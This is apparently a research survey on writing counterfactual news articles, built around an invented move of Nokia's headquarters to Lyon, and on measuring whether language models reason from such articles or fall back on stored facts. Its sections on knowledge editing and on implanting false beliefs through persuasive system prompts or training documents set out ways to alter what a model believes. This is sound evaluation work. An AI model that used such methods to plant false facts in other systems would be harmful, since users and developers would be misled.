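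The first step in writing about Nokia's invented move to Lyon is to look up Nokia, Espoo and Lyon to see which facts change. *Establishing Knowledge Preference in Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) automates this for chains of two to four facts from Wikidata. Its algorithm replaces one entity in a chain with another of the same type, then updates every later link to match. Nokia's headquarters are in Espoo, Espoo is in Finland, and the capital of Finland is Helsinki. If Lyon replaces Espoo, the country becomes France and the capital becomes Paris.

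The answers come from the database, so the writer model's guesses can't affect them. Zhou and colleagues then generated a passage to support each link in the chain, which suits their aim of training models to rely on the context over their memory. In a test of reasoning, passages for every link would give away the answer, so the article should support only the first link.

Wikidata can't tell the researchers how unions would react or what happens to the staff in Espoo. They have to decide for themselves whether the article will cover those subjects. If they plan to ask about the country, the unions and the jobs, their list might look like this:

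| Statement | Source | Rule for the article |
|---|---|---|
| Nokia has moved its headquarters from Espoo to Lyon | The new fact | Must include |
| Nokia's board voted for the move | The researchers' choice | Must include |
| Nokia was founded in 1865 | Background | May include |
| Nokia's shares are listed in Helsinki | Background | May include |
| Lyon is in France | Background | Must leave out |
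| Nokia's headquarters are in France | Follows from the new fact | Must leave out |
| Finnish unions oppose the move | A prediction | Must leave out |
| Nokia cuts jobs in Espoo | A prediction | Must leave out |

A writer model might then produce this opening:

> Nokia has moved its headquarters from Espoo to Lyon after a board vote. The move gives France one of Europe's largest makers of telecoms equipment. The company, founded in 1871, will keep its share listing in Helsinki.

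The next step is to break the draft into single claims. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this for real news. A language model extracts simple facts from each new article and retrieves the stored facts most similar to the article. The model then decides whether the article supports, contradicts or has no bearing on each stored fact. The system marks contradicted facts as false or rewrites them. To check an invented article, researchers would keep the stored facts fixed and rewrite the article instead.

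The Nokia draft contains five claims. Those about the move, the board vote and the share listing match the list. The founding date contradicts it, so the date is changed from 1871 to 1865.

The remaining claim is that France gains a large maker of telecoms equipment. It is true in the invented world and contradicts nothing, but the researchers should remove the sentence because it reveals to the reader model which country the headquarters are in, and the test covers that. Checking only for contradictions, as in ParallelEvents, would let the sentence through, and the model might even add its claim to the list of established facts.

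A subtler draft could reveal the country without naming it as the new location, for instance by reporting that the French finance minister welcomed the decision. One way to catch this is to replace "Lyon" with "City A" and then use an entailment model to test whether the article implies that the headquarters are in France. If "Lyon" were left in, the model might return "yes" for any article about the move, because it may have learned where Lyon is. If it still returns "yes" after the replacement, something else in the article reveals the country. Glockner and colleagues had less need to worry about this, since no model has learned where an invented city is.

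Models may also be worse at this kind of comparison when a contradiction is indirect. Li and colleagues tested their system on conversations in which some changes had to be inferred. If Bob mentions a new job, for example, Jane may no longer be his coworker, though neither says so. On these conversations, the system did about as well as ordinary retrieval, which adds new text without correcting old facts, while on news and simpler conversations it did better than retrieval. The models were Mixtral and Llama 3 8B, and current ones are much more capable. Still, anyone using a model to check articles should test it on planted indirect contradictions.

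### Consistent articles that follow the writer's expectations

The corrected Nokia article might also say that the company has offered its staff in Espoo help with relocating. This detail doesn't contradict the knowledge base or reveal the country, and a human reviewer would find it realistic. But the writer model predicted it, and a reader model could make the same prediction without the article.

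Checking the articles for realism doesn't make them harder for the reader model to predict. It may make them easier to predict, because reviewers who discard unrealistic events will tend to keep the ones that match their own expectations.

In NeoQA, GPT-4o wrote the outlines before it wrote any articles, so apart from the influence of the random draws, the outlines reflect its predictions of what is likely to happen. The later checks compare each article with an outline, so an article can pass all of them and still reproduce those predictions. Using a different model as the checker might catch more errors, but it wouldn't solve this problem, because the article already matches its outline.

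A stricter rule would be to delete every claim that isn't on the list. That would remove the offer of help with relocation, but also most of what makes the article believable. If the list were short, the article would say little more than the bare statement, and many consequences of the move would again be left unspecified.

Researchers can keep more of the detail if they choose it themselves. For each point the article has to settle, they can list several outcomes, including some unlikely ones, and draw one at random before the writer model starts. Zheng and colleagues did something similar on a small scale by writing two versions of a future British election, one with a close result and one with a landslide. In the Nokia article, the outcome drawn might be that the company hires more people in Espoo after moving its headquarters away. Few models would predict that, so a reader model that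 reports it has most likely taken it from the article.

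## What background about real entities adds and gives away

The rules for the Nokia article allowed two true background facts, that the company dates from 1865 and that its shares trade in Helsinki. Neither reveals where the new headquarters are. Both make the report more believable and help the reader model identify the company, but they may also trigger the model's association of Nokia with Finland, and so the answer that the article should replace.

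### What a model can infer from a description

A reader model needs to know roughly what an entity is before it can work out what news about that entity implies. *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a one-sentence definition helps. Its 170 multiple-choice sentences cover TV shows and natural disasters too recent for the models to know, along with some invented people. For example, given a definition of *Dracula* as a drama horror serial, the model should choose "scared" as the way the show makes people feel.

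GPT-Neo, a small model with 1.3 billion parameters, chose correctly 34 percent of the time without a definition of the entity and 60 percent of the time with one in its prompt. It scored 28 percent when the prompt defined a different entity, so extra text alone didn't help.

Some of the gain probably came from copying, because 92 of the 170 answers appeared in the definitions. But the definitions also helped when they didn't contain the answer. Onoe and colleagues had the models fill in missing words in 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, and the definition contained the exact missing words for only 29 of them. The definitions still reduced GPT-Neo's perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct words a higher probability, from 38.8 to 22.5. On a separate set where the definition always contained the missing words, perplexity fell by a larger proportion, from 21.1 to 3.2.

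In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. They also tested other kinds of fact, including company headquarters. When they replaced the bare statement with a fluent background passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it, all 31 models gave the false answer more often, by a median of 19 percentage points.

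Some of the passage's effect may come from repetition rather than detail. Repeating the bare statement once raised the share of false answers to between 85 and 97 percent in every size of Pythia, an older family of open models. A news article also tends to repeat its main fact, so comparing it with a single sentence tests the effect of repetition as well as background.

Another experiment by Fouilhé and colleagues is closer to adding neutral background. They inserted Wikipedia text about the country, with its capital's name removed, between the false statement and the question. They report in the main text that this made Pythia models answer with the true capital more often as the passage got longer, but in an appendix they report no apparent effect. Text about the false capital's own country did not help significantly more than text about an unrelated country. So there is good evidence that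 a passage arguing for the false fact makes models more likely to use it, but little evidence that true background does the same.

### How familiar names bring back the old fact

Du and colleagues compared 50 real and 50 invented entities for each of 122 relations, such as a country's official language, to measure how much familiarity matters. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the context changed answers significantly less for the real entities in 73 relations for open-ended questions and in 61 for yes-or-no questions. The difference generally grew with model size, and the smallest model showed none.

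This pattern is common but not universal. Of the 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, 17 gave the true capital clearly more often for countries with frequently used names. In the largest, Qwen3-32B, name frequency made no difference. The kind of fact also mattered. On average, the models gave the true answer 58 percent of the time for official languages but only 7 percent for company headquarters, perhaps partly because some models hadn't learned the headquarters to begin with.

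The wording of the prompt can matter more than the background. Qwen3-14B never gave the true capital when the prompt ended with an ordinary question, but it did so 95 percent of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the same phrase for another country. Comparisons of real names with invented ones therefore need identical wording.

#### CHED: a related word before the question

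In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured how easily nearby text brings back a fact that an edit has replaced. Their benchmark, CHED, uses 21,782 edits from CounterFact. For each edit, they collected the entities that Wikidata links directly to the subject, the old answer and the new answer. They kept words that were rare in the collection and close in meaning to the original entity, then had GPT-4o mini write a sentence of at most 20 words around each one.

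One edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer. The researchers put a sentence in front of "Michael Jordan is a professional" and checked how the model continued. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B after 1,000 edits with MEMIT, a method that rewrites a model's weights directly.

| Sentence before the test prompt | Word in the Jordan example | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
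| None | | 90.9% |
| Names the subject | Michael Jordan | 86.4% |
| Names the old answer | basketball | 46.4% |
| Names the new answer | soccer | 93.6% |
| Names something linked to the subject | Magic Johnson | 82.2% |
| Names something linked to the old answer | FIBA | 72.7% |
| Names something linked to the new answer | football | 88.0% |

The 46.4 percent figure probably overstates how often the model went back to the old fact. An edit counted as successful only if the model's continuation, up to 50 tokens long, gave the new answer and left out the old one. A continuation such as "soccer player who once played basketball" would fail, and a sentence about basketball makes such a continuation more likely. The fall to 72.7 percent is more worrying for anyone who writes background, because a sentence about FIBA, basketball's governing body, doesn't have to mention basketball.

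To test whether the related words were responsible, Park, Choi and colleagues replaced them with random ones and checked only the first ten tokens of each response. With words linked to the old answer, 86.5 percent of edits succeeded, and with random words, 88.2 percent did. The difference was larger when the sentence came in a user's message, at 73.9 percent against 85.2 percent. The researchers suggest that training makes models attend more to what users write. If so, an article that a user pastes into a chat could distract a model more than the same text without chat formatting.

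Newer editing methods are much less fragile. In *SUIT* (2025), MEMIT averaged 74.5 percent across CHED's six kinds of sentence, compared with 91.0 percent for AlphaEdit, a later method, and 93.7 percent for SUIT itself.

CHED also tests facts stored in the weights, without restating them in the prompt. When an article is in the prompt, it states the new fact alongside the distracting background, so the old answer should have less of an advantage. The risk of getting the old answer is greater when researchers train a model on the Nokia articles and later question it without them. A sentence about Aalto University, whose main campus is in Espoo, might then be enough to make the model name the old headquarters again.

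Background can also help a trained model recall the new fact. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that models edited with long texts often failed to recall facts from later in the text. Putting the original preceding text before the question almost restored the probability of the correct answer. A test question that repeats an article's background may therefore make the fact seem better learned than it is.

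### MemoReason: the same questions with invented names

Researchers could avoid old facts altogether by inventing the entities, but familiar names may help a model reason. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) measured this by asking the same questions about real and invented versions of a document.

The researchers started with 100 documents, mostly introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous subjects such as Toyota and the Apollo program. Each document has 12 questions, three of each of four types: finding a stated fact, arithmetic, reasoning about time, and other inferences. Of the three questions in each type, one has an answer that changes when the entities change, one has an answer that stays the same, and one can't be answered from the document. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and marked the names, numbers and dates to replace. Fifteen people then spent about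 200 hours in total checking the drafts and corrected almost half of the questions and answers.

The researchers made ten invented versions of each document, which gave them 12,000 invented tasks to compare with 1,200 real ones. The replacements followed rules that kept each document coherent. For example, if a text reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. The researchers checked that the invented names had no match on Wikipedia or the wider web. They also softened some descriptions that would identify the original, such as "the greatest sprinter".

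In one invented document, a country called Velanthor was liberated in 1938 and its Sovereign Pact Stability Council was formed in 1949. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered nine instead of eleven when asked how many years passed between the two events.

All nine models were significantly less accurate on the invented documents for reasoning questions whose answers changed with the entities, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. The largest drop for any single question type was 15.7 points, for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on inference questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model overall, dropped 9.6 points on the same type. On reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same, only three models did significantly worse.

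The effect looks smaller across all questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.7 percent on the real documents and 92.3 percent on the invented ones, but its error rate was still almost 1.8 times as high on the invented documents.

#### Familiarity without copying

Real-world answers accounted for only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of the models' errors on reasoning questions about the invented documents. They would have appeared often if the models were recalling them instead of reasoning. The low rate alone isn't very surprising, since a question about Velanthor is unlikely to prompt recall of the real country. Tighidet and colleagues therefore ran another test with four models, keeping the real names and changing only the numbers and dates. The real-world answer still accounted for only 2.0 to 3.2 percent of errors.

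Familiarity therefore seems to help models reason even when they aren't copying a stored answer. A familiar name might make it easier for a model to keep track of who did what, or to recall a related fact that the document leaves out, but the experiment doesn't identify the mechanism. In OLMo-3-7B-Think, the only model for which the researchers made this comparison, the drop had no clear relation to how often the names appeared in the training data.

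However, a model could answer questions about the original documents from memory, because the answer it has stored is usually also the correct one. Counting errors on the invented documents would not reveal this. The models have also probably read the original Wikipedia text in training, so the invented documents take away a familiar passage as well as familiar names, and either loss could explain some of the drop.

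More reasoning didn't remove the difference. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort, did 3.1 points worse on the invented documents at low effort and 4.4 points worse at high effort, though that increase was not statistically significant.

Tighidet and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks could not isolate this effect. CofCA, a 2024 benchmark of counterfactual multi-hop questions, also reported lower scores on invented material, but it used different passages and questions for the real and invented conditions, so the invented set may have been harder. Other researchers had a model rewrite each passage, which can move the evidence or change the steps needed to reach the answer.

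#### Replacing only some of the entities

A news article about an invented event usually mixes real names with false details, so it resembles a document in which only some entities have been replaced. Tighidet and colleagues tested this with seven models by replacing between 10 and 90 percent of the entities at random. Accuracy fell as they replaced more entities, was lowest at 50 to 80 percent, and then rose slightly in six of the seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.9 percent with 80 percent of the entities replaced and 92.3 percent with all of them replaced.

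They attribute the low point to conflict between the changed details and what the models know about the remaining real entities. That is plausible, but the recovery was 0.4 to 0.9 points, too small to establish that mixed documents are harder than fully invented ones. It is clearer that the mixed documents were harder than the originals.

### Renaming real entities

Another option is to keep a real story and change only the names, but even this can lower accuracy. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) tested whether models recognise mock politeness in 170 scenes, first with the original names and then with pseudonyms, keeping the dialogue, plot and relationships the same. Four of the five models lost between 3.5 and 9.7 points on average.

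Replacing names with labels can hurt performance more. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) used a tool that replaces names like "London" with numbered labels like "location 1". GPT-4o mini's score then fell from 80 to 32 percent on RGB, a test of answering questions from retrieved documents, but stayed at 70 percent on MuSR, a set of long multi-step reasoning problems.

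The tool sometimes removed information needed to answer a question. In one question about solar eclipses, it replaced the Earth and the Sun with labels, and the model could no longer tell which answer was right, so it is unclear how much of the drop on RGB came from losing familiar names. The researchers also found that each entity needs its own label. When they replaced every name with the same marker, the MuSR score dropped to 52 percent. Telling the model that the text was anonymised made no consistent difference.

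Replacing names with labels can also improve answers. Four of the five models did better with labels on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Deußer and colleagues suggest that familiar names had been triggering false associations.

A model may still recognise an entity after its name is changed. Finance researchers have studied this because a model whose training data covers what happened to a company's shares can appear to predict it from old news. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, also worried about a *distraction effect*, in which general knowledge of a company interferes with how the model interprets the news. They hid each company's main products as well as its name, using Google's Knowledge Graph to find the products.

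Details such as a drug approval or a number of stores can identify a company even when its name is masked. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), commercial models picked the right company from four candidates for 62 to 74 percent of news items with the names masked. Guessing from how often each company appears in the news would have been right 28 percent of the time.

Mullins describes a stricter method called *entity neutering*. One model masks identifying terms and paraphrases the text until a separate model can no longer name the company. Across more than 500,000 financial articles, this reduced identification to chance. When the company was no longer identifiable, the original and rewritten articles received the same sentiment rating more than 90 percent of the time. But a multi-hop question may depend on the details that the rewriting removes.

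### Choosing the names

For the Nokia test, researchers could keep the real names, rename the company, or invent the company and its surroundings.

| Names in the article | What a correct answer can show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Real: Nokia moves from Espoo to Lyon | The model uses the new fact in place of one it knew | A wrong answer could come from the old fact or from poor reasoning |
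| Renamed: "Ostrivel" replaces "Nokia" and the other details stay | The model doesn't need the name to answer | It may still recognise a Finnish telecoms company that dates from 1865 |
| Invented: the company, cities and countries are all made up | The model can combine facts from the text | It has no known fact to give up, and the text must supply every link |

Only the real version can show whether a model drops something it had already learned. An invented world is better for testing whether a model can follow an argument in an unfamiliar text. Before using a renamed version, researchers should ask a separate model to identify the company, because if it can still name Nokia, the new name has hidden very little.

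Researchers could also combine real and invented names by having an invented company move from Espoo to Lyon. The reader model has no stored headquarters for this company, but it can still use stored information about Lyon to answer "France". If it gets the country right for the invented company but wrong for Nokia, with the same wording in both articles, it can evidently connect Lyon with France. Its stored information about Nokia is then the likely obstacle. If it gets both wrong, the old headquarters can't be the only problem. Using several invented names would make the result less dependent on any one name's associations.

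Whichever of these choices researchers make, a model can still answer the union question from its prior. To find out whether the news affects that answer, they also need a matched article with the same entities, style and length that doesn't report the move.

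## Whether models reason from an article placed in the prompt

To answer that Nokia's headquarters are now in France, a reader model has to set aside its knowledge that they are in Espoo and keep using its knowledge that Lyon is in France. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) calls the first step *contextual override* and the second *selective retrieval*. Its example question is which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy.

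They describe two ways a model can fail. It can ignore the context and answer from memory, in this case "France". It can also overfit to the context, repeating what the prompt mentions even when it is irrelevant to the question. A model that overfits to the Nokia article might also place Ericsson's headquarters in Lyon, although they are in Stockholm.

Few experiments on these failures use news articles. Most put a single sentence in the prompt, and some use a list of facts, so their results may not apply to an article of several hundred words.

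### Combining a new premise with old knowledge

Yamin and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a one-sentence premise of the form "Assume that X causes Y", then asked a yes-or-no question about whether one event causes another. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table shows results for models without extra training.

| What the premise does | Example premise | Example question | Accuracy |
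|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats known information | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain cause damage to infrastructure? | 90–100% |
| Adds information | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts known information | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | Near 50% |
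| Has no bearing on the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | Mostly high |

Finetuning GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy to about 90 percent when the premise added information, but made little difference when the premise contradicted what the model had learned.

The low score on contradictions is hard to interpret because the answer key is debatable. A language model generated the chains of events, and according to the answer key, if rain makes deserts expand, it also helps cacti. But too much rain rots a cactus's roots, and the premise doesn't change that. A model that answers "no" may have accepted the premise but reasoned from a different fact. A model that always ignored the premise would also score well below 50 percent if the premise reversed most of the right answers. Yamin and colleagues describe the responses as switching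 between stored and supplied facts.

Their second experiment has a firmer answer key. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch on an invented set of entities and relations. Training continued until the models could combine two stored facts in pairs they had not seen combined before. The researchers then finetuned them on counterfactual premises of three kinds, in equal numbers:

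- The premise changes the first link in the chain. If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there?
- The premise changes the second link, as in the Eiffel Tower question.
- The premise is irrelevant. If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?

The models soon learned to repeat the entity named in the premise. This is always the right answer when the premise changes the second link, so they did well on those questions, but they never did well on questions where the premise was irrelevant.

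Finetuning in general didn't cause the failure, since it brought the models to 100 percent on a control task that had no counterfactual premises and required them to write out the steps between stored facts. When the researchers mixed counterfactual examples into the original training, accuracy on the worst of the three kinds also approached 100 percent. Small transformers can therefore learn when a premise matters, but later narrow finetuning taught them a shortcut.

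The same shortcut works on the question about Nokia's city, because a model can answer it correctly by repeating "Lyon". A question about Ericsson would show whether a model is using the shortcut.

Yamin and colleagues suggest that commercial models tend instead to ignore the premise, because their later training rewards answers that match known facts. Evidence from Fouilhé and colleagues suggests that the effect of later training varies between model families. They used one-sentence false statements, such as one naming the wrong capital, to compare base models with versions that had received later training. This training lowered the share of answers from memory by an average of 12.7 percentage points in the Qwen3 family but raised it by 20.9 points in Ministral-3 Instruct.

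### How readily models follow a single sentence

Recent models nearly always use an answer given in the prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gave five models one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, and asked about the same fact. The table shows the share of responses that followed the false sentence. The first two conditions used about 450 facts and the third used 100.

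| Model | Sentence and question only | After the model had given its own answer | With an instruction to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

When the prompt instead told models to answer only from the document, all five followed the false sentence every time.

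The high figures in the first column don't just reflect gaps in the models' knowledge. Without the false sentence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 52 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 62 percent, so for many of the facts the models had no correct stored answer to override. But even for the best-known third of the facts, both models followed the false sentence 98.7 percent of the time.

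How well known a fact was mattered more once a model had given its own answer. GPT-5.5 then switched to the false answer for 94.6 percent of the most obscure facts and 71.0 percent of the best-known ones. Jeripity Venkata attributes this change to the model having already committed to an answer. However, the prompt in this condition also introduced the sentence with "New source disagrees", which alone might make a model more cautious. DeepSeek V3's low figure in the second column also needs careful interpretation, because about a quarter of its responses gave neither the true answer nor the false one.

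These results look far better than the near-chance scores Yamin and colleagues found with contradictory premises, although both experiments used one sentence. The questions tested different abilities, and a model can follow a new fact almost perfectly yet reason poorly from it. Jeripity Venkata's models only had to repeat a name from the prompt, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 had to infer something the premise didn't state.

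#### Copying and reasoning in New News

New News pairs one-sentence news items with questions of both kinds. Park and colleagues wrote 15 items in each of five areas (mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and events), with five multiple-choice questions per item. They tested six Qwen 2.5 models with the news in the prompt. The two smallest, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, struggled to answer correctly, while the models with 3 to 32 billion parameters did well.

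In one coding item, the news is that the Python library numpy now accepts "dim" as another name for its "axis" parameter. The model must choose what a short piece of code prints when it sums a small table using "dim=0". The right answer, [4, 6], isn't in the news, so the model has to reason from the new fact. The wrong options help researchers see why a model failed. A model that ignored the news would choose the error message, and one that confused rows with columns would choose [3, 7].

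Other questions need much less reasoning. One item reports that Andres Patel has become the fastest man over 100 metres, and the question is who holds that title. Another reports a Morse code signal from an extraterrestrial civilisation. When asked whether we are alone in the universe, the model can choose the only option that mentions Morse code. A high average across all five areas therefore doesn't show how often the models reasoned from the news.

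At least one of the news items is also true. It reports that Donald Trump has launched a cryptocurrency called $TRUMP, which he did in January 2025. The Qwen 2.5 models came out before that, but a newer model could answer from memory.

#### Whether the false text has to be fluent

Earlier studies seemed to disagree about how readily models follow false text. As Jeripity Venkata recounts, Longpre and colleagues swapped one name in a passage for another in a 2021 study, and found that models kept their stored answer about 47 percent of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave models fluent counter-evidence written for the purpose, and found that models followed it about 96 percent of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the swapped passages, in which the remaining text still pointed to the original answer. That is plausible, but the two studies also used different models,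 and Jeripity Venkata did not directly compare fluent text with swapped names.

Fluency hardly matters when current commercial models are asked direct questions, because they give the false answer about 98 percent of the time after one blunt sentence. It still helps with the smaller open models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, all of which gave the false answer more often after a coherent passage than after a single sentence.

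Some of that gain could come from the added length alone, so Fouilhé and colleagues also put an unrelated passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question. In Pythia 2.8B, about 128 tokens of this passage raised the share of false answers from 29 to 93 percent, an effect comparable to that of a coherent passage. Results were inconsistent in newer model families, and the unrelated text lowered the share by up to 28.2 points in Qwen3 models and 38.8 points in Ministral-3 models. The subject of the passage therefore seems to matter, at least for those models.

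### Lists of facts and questions about consequences

ParallelEvents includes news articles, but Zheng and colleagues used them only for training. When they tested models on facts in the prompt, they supplied the facts directly, sometimes with worked examples. The main test had 1,314 questions based on 542 facts about 29 events, and they ran it on Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo-3 7B and Gemma-3 4B.

With the facts in the prompt, the models correctly answered 90.86 percent of the single-fact questions but only 32.65 percent of the causal questions about an event's consequences. They declined to answer 44.13 percent of the causal questions. If these averages cover the same runs, the models were right on about 58 percent of the causal questions they answered.

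The gap is partly a failure of reasoning, but some of it may come from how the answers were scored. A response counts as correct if it identifies at least one relevant cause and the right trend. The supplied facts don't include the consequences, so the model has to predict them. For Nokia, the equivalent would be listing the date of the move and the new address, and then asking what happens to shops near the old offices in Espoo. It would be accurate to reply that the list doesn't cover this, and in NeoQA, where models should decline when the evidence is missing, that would be the right response.

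Developers also train models to admit when they don't know about recent events, and a prompt about the 2030s may trigger that response. More elaborate methods, which split a question into steps and looked up a fact for each one, did much worse, averaging 17.09 percent and declining to answer 72.53 percent of the time. Zheng and colleagues report that these methods declined even when the relevant facts were present, but also that they often failed to find those facts, in which case declining would be reasonable.

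The models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the 32.65 percent figure is a poor guide to how a leading model would perform. The gap between repeating a fact and predicting its effects is more likely to appear in leading models too, because the prompt contains the fact but not its effects.

### Press releases and rewritten paragraphs

Wu, Wang and colleagues tested text much closer to a news article. For their benchmark, DocTER, they gave ChatGPT facts from CounterFact, such as "The twin city of Lyon is Manila", and asked it to write a press release for each, in the style of *The Guardian*, with evidence for the fact. The English documents average about 370 tokens. They then compared these documents with the bare facts, using prompts that also contained a few worked examples. The table shows the results for two of the models they tested, where ChatGPT is a version of GPT-3.5.

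| Test | Llama 3.1 8B: press release | Llama 3.1 8B: bare fact | ChatGPT: press release | ChatGPT: bare fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 88.3% | 99.3% | 96.3% | 97.9% |
| Reworded question with unrelated text | 55.6% | 87.3% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Yes-or-no reasoning question | 63.5% | 70.0% | 43.4% | 44.3% |
| Same reasoning question, with examples of step-by-step reasoning | 70.7% | 89.0% | 77.8% | 78.8% |

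The press releases did worse throughout, much as paragraphs did worse than triples in AKEW. Wu, Wang and colleagues suggest that longer, more complex text makes the fact harder for a model to pick out. But a search tool first had to find the right press release in the collection, and it did so for only 89.5 percent of ordinary questions and 62.1 percent of those with unrelated text. Llama's scores were close to these, at 88.3 and 55.6 percent, so much of the gap on direct questions probably comes from the search. Putting the article straight into the prompt would avoid that problem.

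The reasoning questions are the kind the Nokia test needs. In one, the model has to combine the press release with what it knows about Manila to say whether Lyon's twin city is the capital of the Philippines. ChatGPT did poorly on these questions with either form of the fact, and Wu, Wang and colleagues suspect that its safety training discouraged it from reasoning about false claims. But examples of step-by-step reasoning raised its score with press releases from 43.4 to 77.8 percent. The model could evidently combine the two facts, so the lower score mostly reflects how the researchers posed the questions.

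Step-by-step reasoning did not help GPT-4o handle contradictory premises in the experiment by Yamin and colleagues. The questions may explain the difference. Manila is the capital of the Philippines, so each step has one right answer, but the effect of excessive rain on cacti depends on what else the model assumes.

DocTER reports that editing generally worked better when more sentences in a document named both the subject and the new object, so it helps to repeat the new fact in an article. The article also has to state the fact outright. One worked example pairs the fact "Ivanka Trump is a Canadian" with a document reporting that she "may hold Canadian citizenship" through her mother. A careful reader would not conclude that she is a Canadian citizen. Writer models may well hedge like this when a fact is implausible, and a reader model's hedged answer is then faithful to the article.

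#### Chains that are entirely in the text

Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) tested longer chains of reasoning in *CRiT-QA*. They took questions that need two to four steps and had a language model replace the answer to each step with an invented one, then rewrite the supporting paragraphs to match. They also added paragraphs that lead to wrong answers of the right type. In a test about Nokia, such a paragraph might report that the company's research laboratory has moved to Turin.

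The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the key.

| Text in the prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 59.1% | 35.0% |
| Rewritten paragraphs with invented answers | 50.9% | 24.8% |
| Rewritten paragraphs and misleading ones | 47.7% | 19.3% |
| No paragraphs | 0% | 0% |

Yun and colleagues attribute the first drop to the difficulty of overriding memorised facts. But the rewriting also changed the text's sentence structure and flow, and it may have introduced mistakes. Tighidet and colleagues avoided these changes in MemoReason by using the same template for real and invented documents, and still found a drop, so rewriting probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Small differences in CRiT-QA deserve little weight, because Yun and colleagues report both 47.7 percent and 44.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro in what appears to be the same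 condition.

Accuracy also fell as the chains got longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 43.5 percent of two-step questions correctly and 31.1 percent of four-step ones. Longer chains came with more misleading paragraphs, so it isn't clear how much of the decline comes from the extra steps.

The models scored zero without any paragraphs, so they couldn't guess invented names. They might still guess predictable answers, such as how unions would react to Nokia's move. CRiT-QA also tests only part of what the Nokia country question requires. Its text contains every link, and its instructions limit the model to that text, so a model can do well without selective retrieval.

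The evidence on 2026 models has a similar gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well on the invented documents in MemoReason and followed nearly every false sentence in Jeripity Venkata's test. Neither result shows how well it would reason from a full news article that contradicts what it learned in training about a real company.

### What happens when someone challenges the fact

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models use a false fact when the question doesn't mention it, and whether they keep it under pressure. They supplied the facts in persuasive system prompts that Claude had written, rather than in news articles. A system prompt contains the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. Models may give it more weight than an article because training teaches them to follow system prompts.

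One false fact is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers used three kinds of indirect task to see whether the model applied it:

- Practical work, such as writing code for a smart oven
- Questions about consequences, such as safety rules in commercial bakery kitchens
- Rough estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out

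Llama 3.3 70B often applied the prompted facts in all three, though less often when the facts were egregiously false. This is better evidence of reasoning than an answer to a direct question, because the model has to recognize that the fact is relevant. A second model judged the responses, and the researchers excluded any that didn't clearly fit either version of the fact.

The prompted model was much less reliable when challenged. It often gave up the false facts in debates, and it agreed with them much less when instructed to ignore what it had been taught and answer from common sense and first principles. Facts implanted by training on documents usually held up better.

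Slocum and colleagues also tried putting the universe context, their detailed description of the false world, in the system prompt. This variant is the most similar to showing the model an article, and it did worse than the persuasive prompts on every measure they compared. An ordinary article might therefore have less influence than their main results suggest, particularly in a user's message, which lacks the authority of a system prompt.

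### Updating for the task or playing along

These results allow two interpretations. The model may have provisionally accepted the fact, treating it as true while the article is in the prompt and dropping it when better evidence appears. Or it may be answering as if the article were true without believing it, as a person can when answering questions about a novel.

Dropping the fact in a debate is compatible with both. The facts were false, so the other model had good arguments against them, and a person who had believed a single report might change their mind too. The first-principles instruction is even less informative, because a model that abandons the fact is following the instruction. The same goes for the 6 to 12 percent of false answers that the three closed commercial models gave when Jeripity Venkata told them to use their own knowledge. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so a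 model can always return to its old answer.

For comparison, Slocum and colleagues told the model outright to pretend that a false fact was true. It gave the false answer to direct questions but did poorly when they also told it to examine its own reasoning. The persuasive prompts produced much the same pattern, so pretending alone could explain it.

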